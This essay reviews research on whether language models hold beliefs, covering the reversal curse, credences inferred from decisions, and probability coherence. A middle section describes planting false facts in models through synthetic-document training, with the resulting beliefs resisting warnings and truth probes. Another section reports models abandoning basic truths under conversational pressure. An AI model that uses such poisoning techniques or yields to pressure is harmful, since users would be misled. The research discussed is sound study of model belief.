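Training can raise the probability of the title given the name to almost 1 and leave the probability of the name given the title unchanged. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training adds information about the title to the network's representation of the name, without changing its representation of the title to match. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces the problem partly to the training objective.

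These probabilities are coherent as predictions of text, because they concern two different strings of words, but they would not be coherent as credences. Someone who is certain that Hawthorne composed the piece can't also think that any other name is just as likely to be the composer's.

This makes the word "belief" hard to apply. When we learn who composed a piece of music, we think we have learned one fact about a person and a piece, not a way of finishing sentences that begin with the person's name. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it immediately, which would suggest that they have the belief but can't retrieve it. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of such recognition in the models. After training with the name first, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. The researchers knew of no human failure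 as complete as this.

The same models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the invented celebrity facts either in the prompt or through further training. It answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none when it had learned them through training. So the model can reason from "A is B" to "B is A", but training doesn't store the fact in a form that lets it do so later.

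Models are somewhat better at reversing facts that belong to a wider body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues invented words for a hierarchy of animals and objects, and found that a model trained on it could reverse some relations more often than chance. They suggest that related facts can help. A model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings might conclude that eagles are birds partly because of the wings. They also improved the results by having a model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the training data.

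Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts come up rarely. They reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a stranger remedy. They proved that if a simplified one-layer network learns only sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", then when asked who Bob's wife is, it will give every wife in the data the same score. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain nothing about who married whom, makes the right answer score higher than the others. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. In a real model with a billion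 weights, the added sentences raised success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

A model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact as two separate ones. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, so the models sometimes had to predict the first name from the second. On the invented celebrities, one version of this method got 86.4% of reversals right and another got 45.0%. Both fell to 0% if the training never hid the first name. Inside the models, the two directions of a fact looked like separate entries, though the probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

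*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. A model that learns that every viper is a snake would be wrong to conclude that every snake is a viper.

### A web with the wrong threads

The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web. We can change beliefs near the edge, such as "the shop is shut", with little effect on the rest. Beliefs near the centre, such as those of arithmetic, support so many others that giving them up would mean rebuilding much of the web. Quine thought the difference was one of degree and that no belief was completely safe from revision.

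Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, looked for something similar in models with about 100 million weights, tiny by today's standards. If a model starts to classify vipers as vertebrates, it should also answer that they have brains, but its answer on whether they are venomous should not change.

The models were inconsistent even before anyone changed them. They gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. If a model answers that an animal has no brain, it should also answer that the animal is not a vertebrate, but the models' answers followed this kind of implication only 16.5% of the time.

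Hase and colleagues then took 10,444 claims and, one at a time, adjusted a model's weights until it reversed its answer on whether that claim was true. They linked the claim to every other claim on which the model's answer changed as a result. Every claim had at least one link, but the links had little to do with which claims logically follow from others, and the researchers could see no reason why some pairs of claims were linked and others were not. The most disruptive 5% of changes each made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

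After the researchers corrected an answer with one of these edits, the model usually gave the new answer to other wordings of the question too, even where it had been inconsistent before. But teaching a model one sentence at a time differs from pretraining, where most facts it learns appear in many documents along with their causes and consequences.

### Cakes baked at 450 °F

Cake recipes usually call for an oven at about 350 °F (175 °C). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe that the standard temperature is 450 °F (230 °C). This was one of 24 false facts they planted, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely a planted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training.

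The researchers compared three methods of planting a false fact in a model. The simplest was prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a persuasive text before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 such texts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second method, direct editing, changes the weights that link a subject to what the model says about it, so that a model that used to give "350" as the ideal temperature for baking a cake now gives "450". The third was further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which language models wrote as if the false fact were true. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the planted fact all the time.

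They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
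| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

If a model believes the false baking temperature, it should use that temperature even in tasks that don't ask about it. To test this generality, the researchers had the models write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

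Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, but less well with egregious facts. Direct editing did badly and often planted one part of a story without the rest. A model that learned the false law of gravity from documents even used it when estimating how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were in English, the planted facts held up just as well when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

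When 40,000 texts all paraphrased a single description, the model could answer direct questions on the false fact about as well as it could after training on more varied documents, but it was much worse at using the fact elsewhere. This fits the work on reversal, where a model trained on a fact in only one form could often use it only in that form.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would stick to a planted fact when challenged. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should use common sense, asked it to find the error in a text, or had Claude argue with it for four turns. Models given the false claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents that asserted it usually kept it.

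One planted story was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution. In fact, 59% voted against it. After the warning about false training, a prompted model said the amendment had failed, but a model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and prompted it to look for contradictions, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in no more than 10% of cases. One transcript included the common advice of 350 °F but still ended with 450 °F.

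The planted beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer, used as a measure of the claim's plausibility, accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Claims about events after the training data ended had a further advantage because the researchers had picked surprising real events, so the original model often already gave the false version a higher probability.

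Evidence changed the models' answers more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed and correct account, the models became much less likely to assert the planted fact. We would want a believer to respond this way, but the original model was also easily swayed by a search result that gave the false account. It seems to have given great weight to any authoritative text in the conversation.

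In training, by contrast, the models made little use of signs that a source was unreliable. It hardly mattered whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. In another test, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious facts, although the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. Repetition makes claims seem truer to people too, but few people would believe thousands of articles that all began by admitting they were false.

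Truth probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. They did so both for models trained on documents and for models given the claim in a prompt, even though the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. A probe may therefore be detecting what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, whether or not it will continue to do so.

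In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new probes to tell the false ones from the true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts. Among those planted through synthetic documents, they missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. But detecting a false claim this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probes relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise unusually often.

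If belief is a pattern of dispositions, a model that has learned the Kansas story from documents has much of the pattern. It states the false result and defends it even when warned. The model with the false law of gravity has less of the pattern. We could say that it believes the law when solving problems and disbelieves it when marking someone else's work, but we would not normally say this of a person without explaining why they never brought the two together. A representationalist might suppose that the network has stored both laws and that the wording of the request determines which one controls the answer. Either way, we learn more from a description of what the model does with the law in each setting than from a yes or no answer about whether it believes the law.

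### Would a model give up 2 + 2 = 4?

A model can hold to a planted falsehood through four turns of argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models would hold to five of the best-established truths: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

They call beliefs "core" when much else depends on them. This is close to Quine's idea of the centre of the web of belief, and differs from certainty. You may be certain that you had toast for breakfast, but almost nothing else would have to change if you were wrong.

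Ludwig Wittgenstein thought some certainties are like the hinges of a door, which must stay still for the door to turn. The usual example is "I have hands". We don't base this on evidence, because no evidence for it would be more certain than the hands themselves, and if we doubted it, we wouldn't know what to trust to settle the matter. This view is stricter than Quine's. Quine thought experience could eventually overturn even a central belief, whereas Wittgenstein thought hinges are part of what lets us weigh evidence at all. Of the five truths, 2 + 2 = 4 is the best candidate for a hinge, and the capital of Spain is the closest to the edge of Quine's web.

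Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They used four kinds of conversational pressure, which they call epistemic, relational, meta-argumentative and concession exploitation. None of these included evidence against the particular fact in question. They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement about the truth, but not if it only admitted to less than complete certainty.

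Every model firmly rejected the falsehoods at first, but each gave in during at least one conversation. The eight older models typically gave in within three to eight turns, and relational pressure alone was enough for all of them. Some of the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted relational pressure and pointed out flaws in the arguments, but eventually gave in to epistemic and meta-argumentative pressure.

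Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these truths as contested claims, keeping them only as long as they could answer the latest objection. A person with a core belief can reject an argument even if they cannot say what is wrong with it. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics this way, saying he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments.

The experiment shows that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a capitulation if the model gave in even once. Their summary doesn't separate models that said the Earth was flat from models that only suspended judgement, which is a much smaller concession. They also didn't test people, so we don't know how many would hold out under the same pressure and how many would say whatever ended the conversation.

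A more serious gap is that Sokol and colleagues did not put the same pressure on unimportant facts. A central belief is one that is harder to dislodge than others. If models gave up the capital of Spain in five turns and the colour of a minor character's hat in one, that would be evidence of a structured web, even though they gave up both. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not rule out that the five truths were better protected than peripheral ones.

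It is also unclear what the models gave up. They rejected the falsehood again in each new conversation, so any belief stored in the network had survived. What they said when pressed is not enough to show that they changed their minds even for one conversation. A student may agree in a seminar on scepticism that nobody knows whether 2 + 2 = 4, and still count her change correctly afterwards. If a model says it has suspended judgement about arithmetic, we would learn more by asking it to add up a bill. In one conversation, GPT-4o did describe how ships and sunsets would look on a flat Earth. Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that the change had spread to related claims, but they note that a model could say the same things while merely supposing that the Earth was flat.

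### Isolated and unstable beliefs in people

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, so the contradiction did him no harm. But when he noticed it, he changed his mind about the directions. When models with planted facts were shown a contradiction, they often argued vaguely that both things could be true instead.

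Delusions are a more extreme case. Someone with the Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced a spouse or other close relative. We would expect such a person to call the police and search for the missing relative. Some do act on the delusion, occasionally with violence, but others do little and go on living with the supposed impostor. Philosophers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs. Gregory Currie has argued that some are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti replies that they are beliefs, because ordinary beliefs can also resist evidence and fit badly with a person's other beliefs and actions.

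If Bortolotti is right, we can't deny that a model believes in the inverse cube law just because the law is poorly connected to the rest of what the model accepts. But people with delusions usually have countless ordinary beliefs that guide what they do, which is partly why we are willing to count a delusion as a belief too. Whether a model has ordinary beliefs is part of the dispute. Delusions also typically survive overwhelming evidence, whereas the egregious planted facts were among the easiest to dislodge.

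Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend a form of representationalism, think psychologists can learn what beliefs are by discovering how they behave. One of their examples is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they meet evidence against something they believe. People often relieve it by dismissing the evidence or explaining it away. On this view, the stubbornness that Sokol and colleagues looked for is a normal part of how human belief works, especially when a belief matters to someone's sense of who they are.

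The models that defended their planted facts produced the arguments we would expect from someone feeling this discomfort. Those arguments are weak evidence of any feeling, as is a chatbot's statement that it is sad. None of these experiments looked for a state that plays the same role as discomfort, but a supporter of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could. Evidence against a claim would trigger this state, which would then make the model try to explain the evidence away.

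Even if models have no such state, this may show only that their beliefs would be unlike ours. Someone who calmly dropped a belief whenever she saw good evidence against it would lack the usual defensive reaction, and we would admire her for it without doubting that she had beliefs. It is harder to say that the models that gave up the claim that the Earth is round had believed it, because nobody had offered them any evidence against it.

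## Predicting a model's decisions from one inferred belief

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so if a colleague asks, order a test, and accept a fair bet on the result. We can predict all three from how likely she thinks the disease is and what she wants. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether language models can be predicted in the same way. Sokol and colleagues had looked at what models said under pressure, which may differ from what they would do. Smolin and Wilder compared models' statements with their decisions on questions where nobody could be certain of the answer.

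### Sixteen prompts for each case

The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, a model reads a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, including age, weight and any history of high blood pressure, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, the model reads the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. It sees the game as one of the innocent players would have seen it, and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about a social-science experiment and judges whether one group's average result was higher than the other's.

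Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a direct question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The remaining 12 described the decision in three ways, with four versions of each. The model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease reached a given threshold, accept or decline a bet, or decide whether to screen when missing a sick patient was a given number of times worse than screening a healthy one.

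These 12 prompts form matching groups of three. Take a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. For someone with a credence of z that the patient has it, the expected gain is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1

which is positive when z is above 1/3. The same person should therefore screen the patient if the instructed threshold is 33.3%, or if a missed case costs twice as much as an unnecessary screening. The other three groups correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

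Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number, z, lay behind all 16 of a model's responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's credence. Nobody can observe it directly, so they inferred it from the responses, assuming that for each decision

logit Pr(act) = α + β·logit(z)

Here Pr(act) is the probability that the model takes the action, such as screening the patient. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. A higher α makes the model more likely to act at any given credence, and a higher β makes its choice depend more sharply on the credence.

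Suppose α is ln 4 and β is 2. Then the odds of acting are 4 times the square of the odds that the patient is ill. If z is 1/3, the odds of illness are 1/2 and the odds of acting are 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the model acts half the time. If z is 0.6, the odds of illness are 1.5 and the odds of acting are 4 × 2.25 = 9, so it acts 90% of the time. The credence at which a model acts half the time is its effective threshold. This model's threshold is 1/3, which is right for the 2-to-1 bet. If β were 10 and the threshold stayed the same, the model would act about 95% of the time at a credence of 0.4, compared with 64% when β is 2.

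Without some restriction, this exercise would prove nothing, because a single number can encode any behaviour. For instance, each decimal place could stand for the answer to a different prompt. Smolin and Wilder prevented this by requiring β to be positive, so a higher z must make the model more likely to screen a patient, and to bet that the patient is ill, whatever the wording. They also required the model's stated probability to equal z on average, which puts z on the same scale as ordinary probabilities.

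### How well the predictions did

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model, the researchers used about four fifths of the cases to estimate α and β for every decision. On the remaining cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the answers from the decisions.

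They scored these predictions by concordance and R². Concordance, which works like the AUC of a truth probe, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. R² is 0 if the predictions are no better than always giving the model's average response, and 1 if they are perfect.

For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. These models came close to acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold. Weaker models scored much lower. They too were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

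Next, the researchers tried to predict responses to kinds of prompt that they had not used for fitting. For this they replaced the separate settings for each prompt with one formula,

logit Pr(act) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. The model in our example follows this formula with α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 1/3. We can now predict what it will do if we offer it 4 points to 1, which implies a threshold of 0.2. At a credence of 1/3 the odds of illness are 1/2, twice the odds at the threshold. The square of 2 is 4, so the model should accept the bet 80% of the time.

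Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a decision and tested it on the third. They also fitted it to two of the three subjects, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and tested it on the third. For the strongest models, concordance was close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the description and the subject were new. Predictions for weaker models were considerably less accurate than before.

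A single stated probability predicted a model's decisions nearly as well as all its other responses together. Suppose the other responses predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone predicts it with 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5, so the stated probability provides 0.37 of a possible 0.40 improvement, or about 93%. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%. The weaker models' behaviour was less predictable overall, and their stated probabilities predicted it less well.

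The fitted thresholds also showed that weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief, but not in the form of a probability that it compares with the instructed threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

### Does the credence come before the reasoning?

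All 16 prompts told the model to explain its reasoning before answering, so a model might work out a new estimate each time, and its estimates might agree only because the evidence was the same. To see how much the reasoning mattered, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. From each piece, they sampled five answers about how likely the patient was to be ill, or the player to be a werewolf.

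About half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. For example, suppose half the pieces of reasoning lead to an average answer of 10% and the other half to 20%, and individual answers typically differ from the average for their piece of reasoning by 5 percentage points. The reasoning and the remaining randomness then contribute equally to the variation.

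In a second experiment, each model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case, and the researchers collected all 16 responses after each piece. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another, but responses that followed the same piece usually predicted one another better, sometimes much better.

So two conversations with the same network can start with similar credences and end with different ones, which makes it harder to say whose credence z is. This doesn't show that there was no credence at the start, since a doctor who thinks a case through twice may also reach somewhat different estimates. But if a model has just written that the patient's age is worrying, a high estimate may show only that it is continuing its own text consistently. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change of mind, and someone who thinks aloud may not always be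 able to tell the two apart either.

### Real patterns and the chess computer

Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" explains why an interpretationist would care about these results. Suppose a grid of black and white dots forms stripes, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. "Stripes, with 1% of the dots wrong" is much shorter than a list of all the dots and nearly as accurate. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description in this way, and that beliefs are such patterns in people's behaviour.

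For each subject, Smolin and Wilder collected up to 8,000 responses from a model and summarised them with one number per case, z, and a few dozen settings shared by all cases. The summary also predicts responses they did not use to infer z, so for the strongest models it seems to describe a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, define belief in a similar way. They say a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. If this is right and a concordance of 0.9 is good enough, then the strongest models have credences about kidney disease. We can't tell from the definition whether 0.9 is good enough, or why 0.7 would not be.

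Smolin and Wilder do not draw this conclusion. They call belief a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that a model believes anything. For a representationalist, z is so far only a quantity in the researchers' calculations. Dennett himself gave an example of how attributing a belief can predict behaviour without identifying an inner state. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This described the program's play accurately, although the code contained no explicit rule to that effect.

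Researchers could look inside a network for a state that rises and falls with z. If they found one, they could edit it and see whether the model's bets, screening decisions and stated probability all moved together. This would be much like the umbrella test that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, but with a credence instead of a true-or-false label.

Another objection is that many things we would not call believers are just as predictable. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a threshold, and it is more reliable than any of the nine models. Dennett could answer that crediting a thermostat with beliefs does not make it easier to predict, because we can just as easily describe its switch. This answer works less well for a chess computer, whose moves we can predict far more easily by assuming that it is trying to win. Dennett eventually accepted that such a machine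 is a believer, but most people would treat this as a reason to doubt the definition.

A medical risk calculator is a closer comparison. A simple one could compute the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, then apply whichever threshold, cost or betting odds we entered. It would pass the kidney-disease test perfectly. Few of us would say it believed the patient was ill, because it does nothing else with the number. A person with this belief might also advise the patient against certain painkillers, or wonder whether a relative should be tested.

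The calculator can't read a conversation among Werewolf players and judge who is lying. The strongest models could, and the same settings roughly predicted their decisions in both domains, which counts in the models' favour. But 12 of their 13 decisions in each case were the same four choices described in three ways, so we learn little from the experiment about how widely a model uses a credence. Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking models to program an oven and estimate a bakery's costs, though they did not measure degrees of belief.

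Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, worry that behaviour which appears to depend on a belief may be only a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by changing the situation and seeing whether the dog takes account of what its owner already thinks. They say we need similar tests of models, and that in the worst case there may be no fact about what a current model believes.

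Smolin and Wilder's results on unfamiliar prompts partly address this worry. If a model had merely learned to recommend screening whenever a profile mentioned diabetes, we would not expect its choices to change appropriately when the betting odds did. Still, every prompt described a decision explicitly and supplied all the evidence for it, so the model never had to work out for itself that its view about a patient was relevant to something else.

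Smolin and Wilder point out that each decision was also a single step. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines longer games where players have incomplete information. Models often had useful information about the hidden state of the game in their internal activity, but did not maintain it reliably. Even when an accurate estimate was present as the model chose its move, it only weakly influenced the choice. Models also sometimes favoured an option because of the letter that labelled it.

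This doesn't directly contradict Smolin and Wilder, because the two groups used different evidence. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's responses, so z could not include information that never affected a response. The other group read the network's activity, which can reveal information that the network hardly uses. An interpretationist would not call that information a belief. A representationalist might, but would then have to explain why it had so little effect.

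### Probabilities that do not add up

Smolin and Wilder asked about only one event in each case, so they could not check whether a model's credences were consistent with one another. If the probability that a patient is ill is 0.3, the probability that the patient is not ill must be 0.7. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments often violated the rules of probability, in some of the same ways as people's.

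Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such incoherence by calculating how much someone could be sure to win by betting against a model's probabilities. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks, putting each question in a separate session. In one particularly bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a unit on each separate outcome and sold a third of a unit on the combined one would make about 0.011 for certain.

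The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that assigned probability 1 to every stock rising by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. They add that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to any beliefs.

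Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, looked at how models change their probabilities when they receive evidence. Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Jamie is a werewolf. It also thinks that a werewolf would accuse Alex with probability 0.9 and that an innocent player would do so with probability 0.3. If Jamie then accuses Alex, Bayes' theorem requires a new probability of

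(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A model that now gives 0.7 is inconsistent with its own earlier numbers. Chen and colleagues measured such gaps for several methods of getting models to take in evidence. With some methods, the models gave almost exactly the result Bayes' theorem requires, while with others they seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task. The researchers infer that the models' stated assumptions describe the world badly. In our example, 0.7 might be the better estimate if accusations are stronger evidence than the model's earlier numbers implied, and the mistake would then be in the 0.9 or the 0.3.

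More capable models also seem to follow Bayes' theorem more closely, as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violated the theorem when they answered without reasoning, but improved drastically when they could reason and run code. Calculating the right answer with a program shows that a model can apply the theorem, but it is less clear whether the model revises its views this way when nobody asks for a probability.

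*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) used a simpler test, asking models the same question several times. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models given further training on narrow tasks often did. Findings from specially altered models may therefore not apply to ordinary chatbots.

A single number can predict a model's decisions about a single event even if the model's probabilities are incoherent. If its probabilities for "ill" and "not ill" always added up to 1.1, the model would lose money to a careful bettor, but it could still rank 500 patients consistently and treat them accordingly. Incoherence does make the word "rational" in Goldstein and Lederman's formulation harder to apply to the model. But people's probabilities are incoherent too, so the word can't mean perfectly rational unless we say that people have no beliefs.

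### Stated confidence and actual bets

A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its decisions is more damaging. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their confidence about future events, such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue. They then gave each model the odds from a prediction market and asked it to place a bet. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market's odds imply 40%, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its confidence favoured in any setup, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

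The market odds are evidence, but they don't justify the models' bets against the event. After seeing the market's 40%, a model that had said 70% could reasonably lower its estimate to 50%, which would justify a smaller bet on the event. To bet against it, the model would have to go below 40%, and the market's price alone gives it no reason to. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, since all but one of the models chose the right side in every version of a similar bet on a fair coin.

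When Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value their winnings, the models still mostly bet in the same direction, with a correlation of about 90%. The bets were therefore fairly consistent with one another, but not with the models' stated confidence. They may have come from a credence that the models did not report, or from a habit such as siding with the market's favourite.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Models often reported their uncertainty accurately but kept answering as if mistakes barely mattered, even when the penalties were severe. The problem could lie in the models' preferences rather than their beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' findings that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies.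 A model could do this and still have beliefs, just as a doctor who ignored a hospital's instructions about costs would still have beliefs about her patients.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty with tests that require no assumptions about the model's preferences. They had models state the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnose the patient or decline to. Suppose a model states the same 20% probability for two groups of patients but diagnoses the condition only in the first group, and more people in that group turn out to have it. The model's decisions then contain information that its stated probability leaves out.

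This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, but the amount of missing information was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. The other six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same.

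These results fit well with Smolin and Wilder's. A stated probability can be an incomplete summary of what guides a model's decisions and still capture over 90% of the information we would get from the other responses. In Yamin and colleagues' study, the models that did well on decisions did not necessarily have coherent probabilities, which supports treating decision performance and coherence as separate questions.

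Pal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's, but much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a failure. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance and turns down a bet on it that pays 2 to 1. Pal and colleagues would count this as inconsistent, because a bet at those odds is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above 33%. But if the model consistently bets only when its credence is at least 65%, Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would give it a threshold of 65% and predict its choices very well. Smolin and Wilder's test on unfamiliar prompts was stricter because it used the threshold the model was told to follow, and only the strongest models did well on it. Pal and colleagues also used older models, including some small ones, but capability does not fully explain their results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent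 than much weaker models.

Newer models can still act in ways that their stated credence doesn't explain. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models whether a market would go up or down when there was no way to know. As Aggarwal added more professional-looking data to the prompt, the share of responses that committed to a direction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, but the models' stated probabilities hardly changed. Invented data had about the same effect as real data.

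In terms of Smolin and Wilder's formula, z stayed roughly the same while the odds of acting rose about 17-fold, so α must have increased by about 2.8. An interpretationist could say that the data made the models more willing to commit without changing what they believed. But if we may adjust a model's desires whenever its actions don't fit its beliefs, we can reconcile any belief with any action. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a model's preferences stay the same from one patient to the next, and Smolin and Wilder similarly keep α fixed across cases. Neither group tested whether an impressive but uninformative display would change their models' decisions. If it did, we would need to know how a prompt looked, as well as what the model believed and wanted, to predict its decision.

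## Chatbots in character: who would hold the belief?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot plays the first role, it may not have chosen an object at all. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the chatbot will answer each question and, when the guesser gives up, name an object that fits its answers. But if the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits them.

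### An object that nobody chose

Suppose the chatbot has said that its object is not alive, is metal and belongs in a kitchen, and that only a spoon, a fork and a whisk still fit. If the guesser gave up now, it would name the spoon with probability 0.5, the fork with probability 0.3 and the whisk with probability 0.2. The probability that two separately generated replies name the same object is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

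so they would disagree 62% of the time.

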